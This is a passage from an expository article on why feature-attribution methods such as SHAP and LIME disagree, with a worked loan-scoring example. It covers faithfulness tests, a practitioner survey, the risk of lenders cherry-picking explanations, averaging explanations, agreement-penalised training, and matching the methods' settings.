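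The simpler way to find the effect of a specific change is to make it and run the model again. One run at 1.5 months' income returns 22.5 for model A and 37.5 for model B, which resolves a question that could not be answered from the attributions. Broader questions take more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, with over 90% probability, whether small joint changes to ten features matter, provided the output can't change too steeply. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

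### Tests of faithfulness conflict too

Another way to settle a conflict is to measure which explanation is more faithful to the model, but the many measures of faithfulness also conflict. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* examines this problem for local explanations of models that classify tabular data, and Shanklin and colleagues studied it again in 2026.

One reason is that a test can favor methods whose calculations resemble it, as Han and colleagues' tests did. The same problem arises when testing explanations of Model B above. Removing all the debt lowers the score by 30, which supports SHAP's positive attribution, but removing half a month's worth raises the score, which contradicts it.

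Picking the explanation with the best faithfulness score therefore means choosing a test instead of a method. This can still help if the test matches the decision. An applicant who could realistically pay off debt equal to half a month's income needs a test that uses changes of that size. A high score on a test that deletes whole features is little evidence of how accurate the explanation is for such changes.

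### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of explanations of a neural network's COMPAS predictions and also asked which explanation they would rely on. Of the 25 participants, 13 were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers and 12 worked in industry. Each participant saw five of 15 pairs, which covered every combination of two of the six methods. The researchers told participants to assume that the network had correctly predicted a high risk.

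Anyone who saw less than complete agreement then chose which explanation to rely on, or answered "it depends", and gave a reason. According to the paper's main text, Krishna and colleagues selected predictions for high disagreement, but an appendix describes picking the defendant with the highest rank correlation for each pair, which would select for agreement. The share of answers that reported disagreement is therefore hard to interpret, but the choices and reasons are still informative.

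Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the conflicts that included it, and gradient times input in 7%. In 38% of all conflicts they answered "it depends". Their reasons for choosing a method fell mainly into three groups:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The method has better theory or a more recent paper | 33% |
| The explanation fits intuition better | 32% |
| LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data | 23% |

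Participants' reasons for choosing a method varied by method. Of the reasons given for Integrated Gradients, 86% referred to its paper, while 54% of those for LIME were about tabular data and a quarter of those for KernelSHAP were about familiarity. Participants from industry chose KernelSHAP more often than academics did (80% versus 60%).

A method's reputation doesn't show whether it suits the user's question. Judging explanations by intuition is also risky, because people often use them to find out whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, and someone who discards explanations that look odd could miss the evidence. One participant, for example, noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data.

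Some of the "it depends" answers were more careful. One participant wanted to know whether the aim was to compare the defendant with a baseline person or to understand the model's immediate local behavior. Others wanted to see the feature values, consult an expert or combine the explanations.

Of the 14 participants who had run into conflicts between explanation methods in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve the conflicts, and two used measures such as fidelity. The sample is too small to show how common each response is, but it does show that experienced users can lack a method for resolving conflicts.

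### Letting the provider choose

A data scientist who picks a favorite method may just be careless, but a lender may also have an interest in the result. Goethals and colleagues distinguish situations in which the provider and recipient of an explanation want the same thing from those in which their interests conflict. Several explanations can help a team debug its own model. But when a bank explains a refusal to an applicant who suspects discrimination, having several explanations lets the bank choose the one most convenient for it.

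The bank can get a result it likes without altering the model or inventing anything. It can switch methods, change a setting such as SHAP's reference data, or rerun a method that uses random draws. Rerunning can be very effective for near-ties. In the earlier example, a single run gave the wrong main reason 24% of the time, so the bank would have a 94% chance of getting that reason at least once in ten runs.

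Goethals and colleagues use a refused applicant from the Australian Credit dataset to show how much choice counterfactual explanations can offer. To reverse the refusal, one algorithm changes only whether the applicant has a bank account, another only the amount of other investments, and a third all 14 features, including sex and age. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* similarly concludes, on a larger scale, that a malicious user with several counterfactual explanations to choose from can both include and exclude the features they want.

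A bank might use this freedom to hide discrimination, or to discourage unwanted applicants by telling them to double their income while giving others easier advice. A recruiter could tell rejected candidates to learn a programming language while selling advertising for a course in it. These scenarios are hypothetical, so they show what a provider could do but not how often it happens.

Checking each explanation for correctness wouldn't stop this manipulation, because the chosen explanation can be technically correct. In the short term, Goethals and colleagues propose regulation requiring providers to disclose their method and settings, which they acknowledge would reduce manipulation but not eliminate it. In the longer term, they want agreed standards for which method to use in which situation, independent audits, and more use of models that people can read directly.

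Disclosure works better if the lender fixes the settings before it sees any explanations and uses the same settings for every applicant. Those settings should include the random seed, so that the lender can't rerun the software until it gives a reason the lender prefers.

### Averaging the explanations

Combining explanations avoids having to choose one. Rieger and Hansen justify this by assuming that a true explanation $T$ exists. Let $E_j$ be the explanation from method $j$, and $\bar E$ the average over $J$ methods. Then

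$$\frac1J\sum_j\lVert E_j-T\rVert^2=\lVert\bar E-T\rVert^2+\frac1J\sum_j\lVert E_j-\bar E\rVert^2$$

The left side is the methods' average squared error. The last term is their disagreement, which can't be negative, so the average explanation's squared error is at most the methods' average squared error.

Averaging the methods' results can still be worse than using the best method alone. SHAP gives loan length 30 points and LIME gives it 24, for an average of 27. If the applicant wants a comparison with the average applicant, the correct value is 30. The squared errors are then 0 for SHAP, 36 for LIME and 9 for the average, so averaging is more accurate than LIME but less accurate than SHAP.

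The equation holds whatever $T$ is, so it can't show that the average is close to the truth. That depends on how much error the methods share. If each method has an independent error with standard deviation $e$ and all of them share an error with standard deviation $c$, the typical error of the average is

$$\sqrt{c^2+\frac{e^2}{J}}$$

With $e=4$ points and $c=3$ points, one method is typically off by 5 points, and the average of four methods is typically off by 3.6. Adding more methods can't bring the error below 3 points. The formula is the same as for comparisons that share a reference sample, with methods in place of applicants.

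Rieger and Hansen tested averaging on five image-recognition networks, using five methods based on gradients or similar calculations. They replaced segments of each picture, starting with those the explanation ranked as most important, and measured how quickly the network's output fell. A higher score means the explanation ranked important segments earlier. They also tried a weighted average that divides each value by the methods' disagreement at that point plus a constant.

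| Network | Best single method | Average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 78.7 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| ResNet101 | 77.8 | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| ResNet50 | 80.9 | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| VGG19 | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Xception | 75.0 | 76.7 | 76.7 |

The gains over the best single method are mostly small, but the best method varied between networks, and a user wouldn't know in advance which to pick. On two datasets of smaller, simpler images, the averages performed about as well as the best methods. As with other tests that replace parts of the input, the scores depend on the replacement.

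Rieger and Hansen found that weighting by disagreement added almost nothing, but this is only weak evidence against treating disagreement as information, because their weights varied little with disagreement. They divided the value at each point by its disagreement plus a constant, which they set to ten times the average disagreement. A point with twice the average disagreement was therefore divided by 12 times the average instead of 11, which lowered its value by only about 8%.

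AGREE, another method for combining explanations, also takes neighboring cases into account. This can reveal agreement that a single comparison misses, since two methods might give one applicant different attributions but still treat the same applicants as similar. Neighbors are less helpful with errors the methods share, because reference data that are unsuitable for one applicant will often be unsuitable for similar applicants too.

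Averaging makes most sense when the results are noisy estimates of the same quantity. If the methods measure different things, the average may be a quantity nobody wanted. For example, averaging SHAP's results from comparisons with all applicants and with those who nearly passed gives 19 points for loan length and 15 for debt. These figures describe a comparison with a group drawn half from all applicants and half from those who nearly passed. The letter would then give loan length as the main reason, although debt is the main difference from people who nearly passed.

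### Training a model so that methods agree

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* changes the model instead of the explanations. During training, a neural network normally adjusts its internal numbers to reduce its prediction errors. The paper adds a penalty for disagreement between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients:

$$\text{loss}=(1-\lambda)\times\text{prediction error}+\lambda\times\text{disagreement}$$

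The disagreement term falls as the correlation between the two explanations rises. It combines the correlation of the attributions themselves with the correlation of their ranks, because either can be high while the other is low. The developer sets $\lambda$ according to how much accuracy they are willing to give up for more agreement.

The experiments used three tabular datasets with six or seven features. On California Housing, with $\lambda=0.5$, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods rose from 87% to 96% on data that the network hadn't seen. Agreement also rose from 56% to 79% between methods not used in training, such as SmoothGrad and LIME.

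This reduced accuracy, though by less than two percentage points on a dataset about electricity prices. On all three datasets, the networks remained more accurate than logistic regression, which the paper treats as the minimum. A network that did worse would have no advantage over a linear model that people can read directly.

The penalty could produce agreement by making all the explanations equally uninformative. To check for this, the paper added random features with no predictive value and counted how often one appeared in the top five. On the electricity data, the rate for LIME was 11.8% with normal training and 9.1% with the penalty, compared with 98% for random rankings. For SmoothGrad on a bank-marketing dataset, the penalty reduced the rate from 43.1% to less than 1%. The explanations still separated useless features from useful ones, but this doesn't show that they ranked the useful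 ones correctly.

The penalty also made the networks closer to linear. That can't fully explain the increase in agreement, because another technique made them similarly linear but barely improved agreement.

The main objection is that a developer can produce agreement without learning anything about the original model. A lender that retrains its network gets explanations of a different network, which may reject different applicants. In the extreme case, most methods would agree on the main reason if a model used only loan length and ignored debt. Once a model has been trained to make two methods agree, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that either is right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* says that more consensus doesn't make a model inherently more interpretable. The approach is easier to defend as a way to choose between models of similar accuracy, when a lender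 would prefer one whose explanations depend less on the method.

### Matching the settings first

Recent work offers a more direct way to deal with a conflict, which is to find the setting that causes it. Schlegel and Hänsch did this in 2026 when they kept the network and the calculation fixed and changed only the replacement for each image square. Hwang and colleagues did it for reruns by holding the trained model fixed while they redrew SHAP's reference data. Sarpong and Commey's advice to check first that both methods explain the same output and use the same features is the natural starting point. With the other sources of conflict added, a comparison could proceed as follows:

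1. Write down the question, including whom to compare the applicant with or what change the applicant might make.
2. Make both methods explain the same output of the same model, with the same features.
3. Use the same reference data and masking rule.
4. Match the neighborhood and the share of interactions if the methods allow it, and note any difference that remains.
5. Rerun each method to measure its noise, and add samples if the top features keep changing.
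6. Compare the explanations with an agreement score and threshold chosen beforehand.

If the conflict disappears, restoring the original settings one at a time shows which one caused it. If two versions of SHAP still conflict after all these steps, the likely cause is a software error. For methods that can't match completely, such as SHAP and the plain gradient, a remaining conflict may come from the difference noted in step 4.

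In the loan example, the original conflict between SHAP and LIME comes from LIME's bins. A simplified LIME that replaces absent features with the reference applicant's values gives the same attributions as SHAP:

| Method and reference | Loan length | Existing debt |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, four bins | 24 | 30 |
| SHAP, average applicant | 30 | 15 |
| LIME without bins, average applicant | 30 | 15 |
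| SHAP, average near-passing applicant | 8 | 15 |
| LIME without bins, average near-passing applicant | 8 | 15 |

After matching, the lender has to choose between two comparison groups rather than between LIME and SHAP. That choice depends on what the letter is supposed to tell the applicant, and the lender can't make it using agreement scores.

If the applicant wants to know how to get the loan, the lender can run the model on possible changes to the application. The applicant's score is 80 and the limit is 60. Shortening the loan from 48 to 28 months would be enough, and so would paying off debt equal to one and a third months' income.
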